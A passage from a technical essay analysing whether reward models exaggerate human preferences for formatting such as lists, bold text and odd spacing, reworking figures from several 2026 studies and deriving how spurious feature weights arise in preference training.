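0.655³ + 3 × 0.655² × 0.345 ≈ 0.725

so the same people have a win rate of 65.5% when we count individual votes and 72.5% when we count majorities.

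A perfectly calibrated reward model can also have a lower win rate for lists than its raters. If half the prompts ask for instructions, where raters choose the list 90% of the time, and half ask for an argument, where they choose it 41% of the time, the overall rate is again 65.5%. A reward model that learned both preferences would score the list higher for every set of instructions and lower for every argument, so the list's win rate would be 50%.

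To detect amplification, a researcher should therefore turn each score difference into a probability and compare two averages:

- the average of σ(r(formatted) − r(plain)) over the matched pairs
- the share of individual votes for the formatted answer on those pairs

In both examples, these averages are equal. If the reward model had instead learned a two-point lead in every pair, the first average would be 88% and the second 65.5%, which would be amplification.

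A reward model might exaggerate every preference equally, with score differences twice as large as the votes justify for accuracy and tone as well as for lists. The test above would count this as amplification, even though formatting would not have become more important relative to other qualities. A researcher could check for this by dividing all the score differences by whichever single number makes them best fit the votes on ordinary pairs. If the preference for formatting was still too strong, the problem would be specific to formatting.

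Researchers have mostly reported win rates instead, so their results need some reinterpretation.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

The most direct claim of exaggeration comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Four reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, scored the 100 matched pairs per feature that people had judged. Their developers had trained all four on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection. For N pairs, the two main measures are

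skew = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

where mᵢ is 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. In the same way, hᵢ is 1 if most of the human judges chose that version, and 0 otherwise. Skew is simply the win rate, and miscalibration, despite its name, doesn't involve probabilities. The perfectly calibrated reward model in the first example would have a miscalibration of 27.5%, because a majority of three raters would choose the plain answer that often.

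Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. The features' average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the usual way of training reward models turns subtle patterns in the data into exaggerated preferences.

For structure, their own results don't support this conclusion. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as equal to the human rate. Miscalibration was 12.6%, the lowest of the five features, while the other four averaged about 46%. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the figure for structure at about 15%.)

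The averages differ so much because people disliked some of the other features. A majority of judges chose the longer answer in only 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%, while the reward models chose them in 60.1% and 47.5%. Calibration can't explain these gaps, because when people usually reject a feature, a calibrated reward model should reject it at least as consistently, unless their preferences vary a great deal between pairs. Features like these pulled the average human correlation below zero, but structure correlated positively with people's choices.

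Correlations have the same problem as win rates. If only one answer in each pair has the feature and the answers appear in random order, the correlation between the feature and the choice is 2p − 1, where p is the win rate. The correlation is 0.31 for raters who choose the formatted answer 65.5% of the time, but 1 for a reward model that has learned their preference exactly. We should therefore expect a stronger correlation for the reward model even without amplification.

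We can estimate how individual judges voted on structure from their rate of agreement. When a pair had a clear majority, 80.7% of votes agreed with it. If the majority chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and agreement was the same whichever answer won, the structured answer got

0.895 × 0.807 + 0.105 × 0.193 ≈ 74%

of the individual votes. A reward model that had learned a uniform 74% preference would score the structured answer higher in every pair, and would disagree with the human majority in 10.5% of them. The actual reward models scored it higher in 89.5% and disagreed in 12.6%. There is no sign of exaggeration here, although there could still be some in the size of the scores. If the structured answer typically led by four points, the implied preference would be 98% instead of 74%. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report the score differences, but anyone with the pairs could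 compute them in minutes.

The low miscalibration also doesn't mean that the reward models can identify when structure is useful, because they usually favored it even in the few pairs where people chose prose. If people and reward models had each chosen structure independently in 89.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed in 18.8% of pairs. They actually disagreed in 12.6%, which is only somewhat better. Because the two win rates are equal, half of the disagreements, or about 6 pairs in 100, must be pairs in which people chose prose and the reward model chose structure. That is more than half of the 10 or 11 pairs in 100 in which people chose prose.

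### Whose preferences the judges represent

The judges' strong preference for structure is a little surprising. Most judges chose the structured answer in 89.5% of matched pairs, but in the training data it won only 65.5% of discordant pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues plausibly suggest that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. Counting majorities instead of individual votes also accounts for some of the difference.

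The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked participants to pay close attention to the content and formatting of the answers and to justify each choice in detail. Someone who has to justify choosing between two answers with the same content will naturally mention the layout. People who voted casually, or whose instructions didn't mention formatting, might have preferred structure less often. The reward models would then look more biased by comparison, even with the same scores.

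ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in the training data, so the four reward models should be compared mainly with ArmoRM, not with these judges. On the matched pairs that Zhang and colleagues made, ArmoRM strongly favoured bold text but was almost indifferent to lists. This may not mean that the newer reward models developed a preference for lists that wasn't in their labels. GPT-4o was told only to make each answer more structured when it wrote the structure pairs, so many of the rewrites may have bold headings as well as lists, and ArmoRM might have preferred those rewrites just as often as the newer models did. Scoring the 100 structure pairs with ArmoRM, which is publicly available, would settle this.

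The same distinction applies to the other features, including jargon. In the training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of discordant pairs. Their win rate with the reward models was 47.5%, which is much higher than the 20.9% with the judges but not higher than the rate in the data. The reward models may simply have learned from raters who minded jargon less than the judges did.

For formatting, the comparison is consistent with reward models that reproduce their labels fairly accurately. It can't show where a preference for structure in those labels came from, because the preference would look the same whether ArmoRM favored structure itself or better answers had more structure.

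### Retraining that moved reward models away from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct each of the five biases by further training. For structure, they took training pairs in which neither answer was a list and had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer to be more structured, so that in each new pair a plain answer was preferred to a structured one. They used 750 of these pairs, plus 250 ordinary examples from the chatbot arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

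The retraining lowered the reward models' win rate for structure by 10 points, bringing them closer to indifference, but it raised their miscalibration with human preferences from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the original win rate already matched the human one. The same method reduced miscalibration by 17 points for jargon and 23 points for vagueness, both of which people disliked.

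The rise for structure is uncertain, however, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −5.4 to 14.9 points. The interval for the change in win rate runs from −20.2 to 0.2, so it also includes zero, though barely. Both intervals were calculated as if the measurements before and after retraining came from different pairs. They came from the same 100 pairs, so an analysis of which pairs changed would probably be more precise.

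The 750 pairs had little effect, even though 500 planted pairs were enough to create a strong preference for bold, because the planted pairs differed only in formatting. In the 750 pairs, the structured answer had already lost when it was plain, so a reward model could often rank the pair correctly from the content alone and would learn little from it. These pairs mainly teach a model that structure doesn't make up for worse content, rather than how to treat structure when two answers are equally good.

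### How closely public reward models follow their data

Zhang and colleagues tested six publicly available models on their matched pairs. Some aren't strictly reward models. The pairwise model reads both answers together, Skywork-Critic writes out a verdict, and Zephyr is a chatbot.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
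| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3 8B) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| Skywork-Critic (Llama 3.1 8B) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

A 95.5% win rate for bold does not by itself show that a reward model exaggerates raters' preferences. The answer with more bold or italics won 57% to 77% of the human comparisons that Findeis and colleagues analysed, but as the first example showed, a calibrated reward model could have a 100% win rate at either end of that range.

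A better test is to compare a model's preferences with the patterns in its own training data. FsfairX is the clearest case because its data, Preference 700K, is public. Zhang and colleagues report that FsfairX favours every feature they tested except emojis and exclamation marks, and that this agrees with the counts in its data. For three features, the counts can be used to check the size of the preference as well as its direction. Links appeared in 2.15% of winning answers and 1.89% of losing ones, affirmative phrases in 5.58% and 5.19%, and exclamation marks in 15.41% and 15.93%. Only links are strictly formatting, but a reward model should learn all three in the same way.

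| Feature | How often the answer with it wins in the data, if no pair has it in both answers | FsfairX's win rate on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrase | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 49.2% | 28.5% |

FsfairX may have learned the preference for links at exactly the right strength, even though its win rates are all further from 50% than those in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 53.2% preference for links corresponds to a lead of only 0.13 points. If a link gave every answer that same lead, answers with links would win every pair. FsfairX's win rate of 64.5% fits an average lead of 0.13 points if the effect is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so that some answers gain from a link and others lose.

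Exaggeration seems slightly more likely for exclamation marks. With the same spread, a win rate of 28.5% would mean an average loss of 0.2 points, and FsfairX would predict that the answer with the exclamation mark wins 45% of the time, compared with 49.2% in the data. That would slightly exaggerate a very weak dislike. But the spread could be much smaller for exclamation marks, in which case the estimate would match the data.

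The data could still be the source of FsfairX's preferences, since they have the same direction as the patterns in its training pairs. But they may not match its raters' preferences. GPT models supplied most of the labels in Preference 700K, and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured emojis on the matched pairs, yet FsfairX chose the emoji version only 15% of the time. If the GPT models that labelled the data also favoured emojis, FsfairX learned the opposite preference from their labels, perhaps because the answers with emojis were worse in other ways. In that case, a response-pool correlation would have outweighed the raters' preference for emojis.

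The pairwise model might be evidence of a source of bias other than the labels. It chose the emoji version in 70.5% of pairs and the list in 93.5%, much more often than FsfairX did. Zhang and colleagues say that developers have used Preference 700K to train both reward models and pairwise models, but they don't specify which data this one was trained on. If both models were trained on the same data, the labels can't explain the difference, and comparing two answers side by side may give differences in layout more weight.

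### A preference for extra spaces

Some preferences are difficult to attribute to any rater. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for unwanted preferences in the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model without deciding in advance what to test. The model was then the top performer on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

In this method, a language model sees several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the differences. Other language models then rewrite answers to add each feature. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average but makes the answer worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most promising candidates go back to the first language model, which proposes variations, and the process repeats.

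On prompts that asked for opinions about politics, one search began with minor spelling errors, which lowered the reward model's score. It moved on to repeated words, which also lowered the score, then to extra spaces between words, which raised it, and finally to triple spaces. In the final test, triple spaces between words raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which language model did the rewriting. Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

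Human raters are very unlikely to like triple spaces. Many would never see the extra spaces, because web pages normally display several spaces in a row as one. Claude's judgement seems a safe substitute for human votes in this case. Human rater taste is therefore almost certainly not the source, which makes triple spacing the strongest evidence in this section that a reward model can have a preference its human raters didn't have.

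The data could still be the cause. Wang and colleagues didn't examine the training pairs, and odd spacing could correlate with better answers among the 26 million pairs. For instance, text copied from documents might have irregular spaces and also contain more detail. Other reward models also helped filter the labels, so an older model that preferred odd spacing could have passed on that preference.

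The effect of triple spaces varies too much by topic for a simple preference to explain it. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 20 kinds of prompt, with 240 comparisons each, and found it clearly positive on 11, clearly negative on 7, and close to zero on 2.

| Type of prompt | Average change in score from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Asking for support for a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| Asking about the model's consciousness | +2.31 |
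| Asking for an opinion on politics | +1.39 |
| Asking for a how-to guide | +0.25 |
| Asking for help with Python code | −2.20 |
| Asking for a short scientific explanation | −2.34 |
| Asking for a workplace email | −3.68 |

Unusual spacing might change scores by making an answer harder for the network to recognise, though Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation. Many of their sample answers about conspiracy theories, politics and consciousness are refusals or bland disclaimers, which probably score badly. Making a disclaimer harder to recognise could raise its score, while doing the same to a competent email would lower it. If this explanation is right, the answers with the lowest original scores within each topic should gain the most, which would be easy to check. The effect would then come from how the network handles unfamiliar text, and might have nothing to do with the labels.

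The same reward model shows much more ordinary preferences for common formats. Wang and colleagues tested these preferences on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides. They report average score differences as well as win rates, and the score differences can be converted into Bradley–Terry probabilities.

| Format | Change in score, broad prompts | Implied preference | Change in score, how-to prompts | Implied preference |
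|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | 60% | +1.04 | 74% |
| List | +0.02 | 50% | +2.30 | 91% |
| Italics | −0.60 | 35% | −0.74 | 32% |
| Link | −0.84 | 30% | −0.10 | 48% |
| Emoji | −2.20 | 10% | −1.48 | 19% |

The implied preferences are approximate because individual score differences varied widely around these averages. Converting each pair's difference to a probability and then averaging would probably bring most of the implied preferences closer to 50%. These estimates also depend on the reward model's scores being on the right scale in general.

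The reward model's preference for bold on broad prompts doesn't look exaggerated. It preferred bold about 60% of the time, and people in Findeis and colleagues' arena data chose the answer with more bold or italics 57% of the time. The reward model was indifferent to lists on broad prompts but favoured them 91% of the time in how-to guides, where lists are most useful. A person might well do the same. The 91% could be too high, but only human votes on the same pairs could show that.

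### Pairs in which voters chose the less formatted answer

Arena-StyleConflict, the arena test in *BiasReducer*, seems to show that style influences reward models much more than it influences people. Liu and colleagues started with 140,000 votes and kept English conversations with a single question, no code and a clear winner. From these, they selected pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, the markup for lists, bold and headings. They then kept only the pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and sampled 1,000 of them.

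| Reward model | Agreement with the voter |
|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | 22.9% |
| GRM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 34.1% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2 3B) | 36.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 50.7% |
| Average | 32.8% |

The reward models averaged below 50%, which is worse than guessing, but Liu and colleagues selected the pairs by the votes, and this alone can produce very low scores. Suppose voters choose the longer, more formatted answer 60% of the time on every pair. A perfectly calibrated reward model would always score that answer higher, so it would get 0% on the pairs where a voter chose the other one. A second voter from the same crowd would agree with the first on only 40% of these pairs.

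If preferences differ between pairs, the best possible score is higher. Suppose voters choose the more formatted answer 80% of the time in half the pairs and 40% of the time in the other half, which again gives 60% overall. On the selected pairs, where the voter chose the less formatted answer, a calibrated reward model would then agree with the voter 75% of the time, and a second voter would agree 50% of the time. So the ideal reward model could score 0% or 75%, depending on how much voters' preferences vary from pair to pair. Each pair has only one vote, which isn't enough to measure that variation.

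The differences between reward models are more informative than the average. All five scored the same pairs, and the 30-point gap between RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2 is far too large to be chance. Some reward models must rely much more on length or formatting than others, or be much worse at recognising what voters liked about the shorter answer. The reward models differ in their training data, pretrained models and training methods, so the gap doesn't show where the bias comes from.

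A low score on Arena-StyleConflict may also have little to do with formatting. In every pair, one answer is much longer and has at least as much Markdown as the other, so the set could include pairs in which neither answer has any formatting. A reward model with a strong preference for length and none for lists would score badly. A low score also doesn't rule out the training data as the source of the bias, because the arena's voters aren't the raters who labeled that data. A reward model that faithfully copied raters with a strong taste for long, formatted answers would also score badly.

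Liu and colleagues raised the average to 50.8% by editing the last layer of the reward models to reduce their reliance on features such as length and formatting. Reducing that reliance will nearly always help on pairs in which the voter rejected the longer answer. Testing whether the edited models are closer to people also requires pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer, because the same edits could do harm there. With both sets, a researcher could compare the average probability the reward models assign to voters choosing the longer answer with how often voters actually chose it.

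### Growth during language-model training

Training a language model against a reward model can also increase formatting, separately from any amplification in the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train the chat version of Llama 3 on its own answers with four of their reward models. Bold text and lists became more common in all four cases, even when the reward model's training data had no planted pairs. Starting from a less formatted language model, they found that PPO, which updates the model continually as it writes new answers, increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. Repeated rounds of DPO also increased it more than a single round. This can happen even if the reward model exaggerates nothing, because the language model is trained to get high scores, not to match how often raters chose each format. In the standard theory of RLHF, a penalty with strength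 β keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the best solution multiplies the odds of using a format by e^(lead/β). With β = 0.1, the value in the DPO runs, the calibrated lead of 0.64 points from the first example would multiply the odds of a list by about 600. A language model that began with lists in 27% of its answers would end with them in more than 99%, although its raters preferred the list only 65.5% of the time. Real training stops far short of this, but a large increase in formatting is still not evidence that the reward model's own preference was stronger than its raters'.

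## Why accurate labels can still teach a formatting bias

A reward model can acquire a formatting bias from accurate labels because better answers tend to have lists, as in the two-generator example. Moya and colleagues work out when this leaves a lasting weight on an irrelevant feature. Their theorem covers almost any dataset, but not the case that the Bradley–Terry model describes.

### How quality turns into a weight on lists

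The proof concerns DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Moya and colleagues assume a log-linear model, in which an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. The DPO loss then has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result also applies to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Some features are causal, meaning they make an answer better, and others are spurious, meaning raters would make the same choices if only those features changed.

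The simplest case has one causal feature, quality, with weight w_q, and one spurious feature, having a list, with weight w_f. For each pair, let Δq be the chosen answer's quality minus the rejected answer's. Let Δf be 1 if only the chosen answer has a list, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Five averages over the training pairs matter:

- μ_q and μ_f, the averages of Δq and Δf
- S_qq and S_ff, the averages of their squares
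- S_qf, the average of Δq × Δf

For lists, μ_f is the share of pairs in which only the winner has a list minus the share in which only the loser does. S_ff is the share of pairs in which exactly one answer has a list, and S_qf is positive if lists tend to be in the better answers.

Each pair pushes the list weight by (1 − σ(d)) × Δf, where d is the chosen answer's lead. For small leads, 1 − σ(d) is close to ½ − d/4. Training settles where the average push on each weight is zero:

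S_qq · w_q + S_qf · w_f = 2μ_q

S_qf · w_q + S_ff · w_f = 2μ_f

Solving for the list weight gives

w_f = 2 (S_qq · μ_f − S_qf · μ_q) / (S_qq · S_ff − S_qf²)

The theorem extends this to any number of features. If μ_f or S_qf is nonzero and no feature duplicates the others, then w_f is "generically" nonzero too, meaning that the two terms in the numerator cancel only for special combinations of values.

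Moya and colleagues call the first term mean spurious bias. Lists are more common among winners, so the loss falls when lists add to the score. The second term is correlation leakage, in which some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on lists. Leakage works against lists in this example. If better answers have more lists but lists have no surplus among winners, the formula gives lists a negative weight. The quality weight has credited those answers with more wins than they got, and a penalty on lists makes up the difference. A preference for lists therefore needs a surplus larger than quality can explain:

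μ_f > (S_qf / S_qq) · μ_q

### When a model that recognises quality ignores lists

The two-generator example shows the exception. If the quality feature is which generator wrote the answer, Δq is 1 when the strong generator wins and −1 when it loses. This gives μ_f = 0.16, μ_q = 0.4, S_qf = 0.4 and S_qq = 1. Both of the theorem's conditions hold, but the numerator is 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.

The cancellation happens whenever raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality, and the reward model can measure that quality. The loss is then lowest when the reward model uses the raters' own weights, which include a weight of zero on lists, however large the leads are. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory uses only the averages, so it doesn't require raters to follow the Bradley–Terry model. But when raters do follow it, the averages constrain each other in a way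 that makes the list weight zero.

A reward model that recognises quality perfectly can still learn to reward lists if the labels are more certain than its predictions. Suppose the better answer always wins, and the reward model scores it two points higher in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the better answer only an 88% chance of winning. Suppose also that, when only one answer has a list, it is the better answer 80% of the time. A small positive weight on lists then raises the predicted chance that the better answer wins in four of these pairs for every one where it lowers it, which reduces the average loss. With the two-point lead held fixed, the best list weight is 0.79. With a four-point lead, it is still 0.71.

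This reward model ranks every training pair correctly, because the 0.79 points it adds for a list can't overturn a two-point lead. But on matched pairs, it would choose the list every time. If the raters had picked the better answer only 88% of the time, regardless of which answer had the list, the best list weight would have been zero. So more accurate labels can create a formatting bias that noisier labels would not.

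Stopping training early has a similar effect. Before training, all leads are zero and each pair has half its maximum effect on the weights, so if lists have a surplus, the list weight starts to rise immediately. Further training may bring it back to zero, but most developers make only one pass through the data. Still, the more common cause is that reward models recognise quality imperfectly.

The theorem's other assumptions fit reward models only roughly. A reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, but training changes the hidden state as well as the weights. The small-lead approximation is very good for a lead of half a point but poor for a lead of two points, where the true push is 0.12 and the approximation gives zero. Wang and colleagues found that an emoji alone could change a reward model's score by more than two points. The assumption that raters are indifferent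 to formatting is doubtful for people and clearly wrong for GPT-4 Turbo.

### More data and a change of setting

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall after deployment into two parts. The first comes from having a limited sample and shrinks toward zero as the number of pairs grows. The second is the gap between the best weights for the new setting and the weights that unlimited training data would produce. It doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind can't reduce it.

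A spurious weight does no harm while lists keep the same relationship with quality. When the relationship changes, the average log-probability of the correct choice changes by roughly

½ · w_f · (new μ_f − old μ_f)

The approximation again assumes small leads. Reward models are especially likely to face such a change because the language model in RLHF learns to add lists to weak answers as well as strong ones, which removes the correlation that made lists informative.

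Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network on artificial data with causal and spurious features mixed together, so the network couldn't read either directly. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network chose correctly only about 25% of the time, and larger training sets didn't help. This supports the claim about data of the same kind, but a more capable network might be able to recover quality from the mixture and rely less on the spurious features.

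### Labelling equal answers by coin flip

Tie training adds tied pairs to the data and leaves the original pairs and the loss unchanged. For lists, a tied pair could be the same answer written once as a list and once as prose, with the preferred version chosen at random.

The coin flips lower the listed answer's win rate. In the two-generator example, a reward model that could detect only lists gave them a weight of 0.59, because the listed answer won 64.3% of discordant pairs. Adding one tie per discordant pair lowers the listed answer's overall win rate to 57.1%, and the best weight falls to ln(0.571 / 0.429), or about 0.29. Ties don't directly affect the quality weight, since the two answers don't differ in quality.

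The general formula has the same logic. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture and every tie differs in formatting, the new list weight is at most

α · S_ff / (α · S_ff + 1 − α)

times the old one, under Moya and colleagues' assumptions. Few ties are needed when formatting rarely differs in the original data. In PRISM, only about 2% of pairs differ in bold or italics, so making ties 2% of the mixture would roughly halve the weight on bold. A few hundred planted pairs can create a bias for the same reason.

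When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the neural network's accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to 70%. Moya and colleagues then trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with quality in the training data.

| Training | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
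|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The improvement is large, but the last two figures are a little odd. A model that still relied on lobby size should do worse when the correlation is reversed than when it is absent, but this one did better. The reversed test may have been easier, or the ties may have pushed some of the weights below zero.

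*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally, and that some ties can increase the model's reliance on spurious features. The paper's less compute-intensive selection method first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then picks the ties with the largest score gap between the two answers. Training with 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels with the correlation reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

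Of these experiments, their emoji test is the closest to formatting bias. Each pair had a safe answer and an unsafe one, and the safe answer was always the correct choice. The researchers inserted different numbers of one emoji into the two answers, usually giving the safe one more in training and fewer in the test. On the reversed pairs, the model was 68.4% accurate when trained with selected ties, which were made by deleting the emojis from a safe answer, and 59.3% accurate with random ties. Even with the selected ties, it got nearly a third of these pairs wrong.

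These language models learned through DPO, without a separate reward model, and the correlations were artificial. Applying the method to real formatting also requires deciding which answers are equally good. If a list makes an answer more useful, the list and prose versions aren't tied, and labeling the pair by coin flip would teach the reward model to ignore a real advantage. For the same reason, a drop in formatting bias after training on ties doesn't show that raters were indifferent.

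### Do networks learn formatting first?

A separate claim, usually called simplicity bias, is that networks learn easy features before hard ones. Once the easy features explain most of the labels, the remaining errors are small and provide little training signal for learning the harder features. Formatting seems an obvious candidate for an easy feature, because bold markers are the same characters in every answer, while a factual error can take any form.

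The strength of a feature in the hidden state also affects how fast the model learns to use it. Suppose the hidden state represents a list three times as strongly as it represents accuracy, and the two predict the labels equally well. The first training step changes the list's weight three times as much, and that weight multiplies a signal three times as large, so the list's effect on the score grows nine times as fast as accuracy's. This difference in speed would no longer matter at the minimum of the loss, because the weights would adjust to the scale. Moya and colleagues' theorem describes that minimum. Simplicity bias concerns how training gets there, which could matter a great deal when training makes a single pass over the data.

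Most of the theory and evidence comes from classifiers, which label one example at a time, and Moya and colleagues argue that it doesn't extend to preference learning. The two settings are similar when a reward model has fixed features, because the Bradley–Terry loss is an ordinary logistic loss on the difference between two answers. But real reward models don't have fixed features, and there is little direct evidence about the order in which they learn them.

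The nearest evidence is from *DynaCF* (2026), in which Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3 on human-labelled pairs of answers. They edited the chosen answers to neutralise formatting, wordiness and tone, measured how much each edit changed the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and gave pairs with large changes less weight in the loss. They varied when they took these measurements and tested a four-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in the hard pairs has the more attractive style.

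| When sensitivity was measured | Accuracy on hard pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (usual loss) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

The set of pairs sensitive to surface edits evidently changes during training. If reliance on formatting had fully developed early, a measurement after the warm-up should have been more useful than it was. This is only slight evidence against the simplest version of the claim, because the edits covered more than formatting and early measurements may be noisy. A better test would save a reward model at many points during its single training pass and compare its win rate for bold with its accuracy on unformatted answers at each point.

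### Formatting that predicts the label in RewardBench 2

Real preference data contains the kind of correlation the theory depends on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short code checks, such as one for more than three bullet points. They ran each check on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark with six subsets, and kept the patterns whose association with the label held up in a separate sample. The last column below follows from their odds ratios.

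| Subset | Pattern | Share preferred, with the pattern | Share preferred, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 19% | 59% |
| Focus | At least three bold passages | 19% | 45% |
| Factuality | Section headers | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Bulleted list under ten words | 56% | 23% |

Formatting correlates with worse answers in one subset and better answers in two others. Raters with a single taste for or against formatting couldn't produce both results. Their taste could vary by task, but differences in how the answers were produced are a simpler explanation, so this is probably a case of response-pool correlation. In a fourth subset, which tests following precise instructions, none of the 95 patterns tested predicted the label.

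The Focus results run opposite to the format bias that Zhang and colleagues documented, although Ravuru and Srivastava say the results independently quantify it. Zhang and colleagues mostly found reward models that preferred formatting, whereas in Focus the formatted answers usually lose. A reward model trained on pairs like those in Focus would, if anything, learn to score bullets lower.

A model won't necessarily use a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on whether one sentence follows from another, though they didn't test reward models. Of the ten patterns they selected, the one most strongly associated with a label had no reliable effect on either classifier, perhaps because it appeared in only about 1% of the relevant examples. RoBERTa also ignored three patterns that BERT used. Both classifiers had the same training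 data and loss, so the correlation alone can't explain what each one learned.

### Where the pressure goes when one bias is suppressed

If lists and length are both proxies for quality that a reward model can't detect, preventing the model from using one makes the other more useful. Suppose the two features predict the winner equally well, vary equally, and have a correlation of 0.5 across pairs. In the small-lead approximation, forcing the weight on lists to zero raises the best weight on length by half. This may be why OffsetBias's win rate for lists rose after training against length bias.

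In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show a related shift in a language model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and the language model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Neither problem appeared when they trained without the penalty.

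The reward model was the same throughout, so the shift happened in the language model. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident. Their experiment didn't measure formatting. Sycophancy didn't change significantly, so suppressing one bias doesn't necessarily increase the others.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Language models with different starting habits can respond differently to the same corrected reward model. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. So even if bold and lists have a win rate near 50%, a language model trained on the corrected scores might use more headers, longer answers or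 a more confident tone instead. Checking this would require training one and measuring those features before and after.

### The case for still calling it a data problem

One could still argue that the fault lies in the data. If raters ignore lists and lists are equally common in better and worse answers, then μ_f and S_qf are both zero, and so is the list weight. *Selective Tie Learning* describes the bias as originating in the training distribution, and tie training works by changing the pairs, not the loss. On this view, the loss correctly trains the model to predict labels, but developers have trained it on answers in which lists are a valid clue.

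The reply is correct about what would prevent the bias, but the same data would not bias a reward model that recognised quality well, provided the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. Blaming the data alone also sets a standard that no dataset can meet, because answers differ in countless ways and developers can't balance features they haven't thought of.

How a developer removes the correlation also matters. Balanced pairs, in which the answer with the list wins half the time, push the list weight toward zero, even if the reward model started with a preference for lists. Deleting every pair that contains a list makes S_ff zero as well, so the equations no longer constrain the list weight. Any preference for lists from pretraining could then survive, because no training pair would count against it.

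## What the pretrained model contributes

If a reward model's training data contains no formatted answers but the model still prefers lists or bold text, that preference probably came from its pretrained model. There is good evidence that reward models inherit some preferences this way, but the evidence about formatting is indirect.

### Representing formatting and favouring it

A reward model computes its score as r = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and the weights w start as zeros or random numbers. Its first scores are meaningless, but h already carries information and usually differs between a list and the same words in prose. If this difference is Δh, the list changes the score by w · Δh. The initial Δh comes from the pretrained model, while a useful w has to be learned in preference training.

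The pretrained model can still influence which way w goes. If w starts at zero, every lead is zero and every pair pushes equally hard, so the first training step makes w proportional to

g = average of [h(chosen answer) − h(rejected answer)]

A list then raises the score if g · Δh is positive, meaning that turning prose into a list moves the hidden state in roughly the direction that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. This can happen even if no training pair contains a list.

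Suppose the hidden state h has only two numbers, and chosen answers exceed rejected ones by 1 on the first and by 0 on the second. In pretrained model A, bold text adds 2 to the second number and doesn't change the first. In model B, it adds 2 to the second and 0.3 to the first, perhaps because B was trained on text in which careful writers used bold. Although both pretrained models represent bold clearly, with w = (1, 0) it adds nothing to the reward in A and 0.3 points in B, so a reward model built from B would score the bold answer higher in every matched pair. Later training steps also change h, so this calculation describes only the beginning of training.

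### Different pretrained models trained on the same pairs

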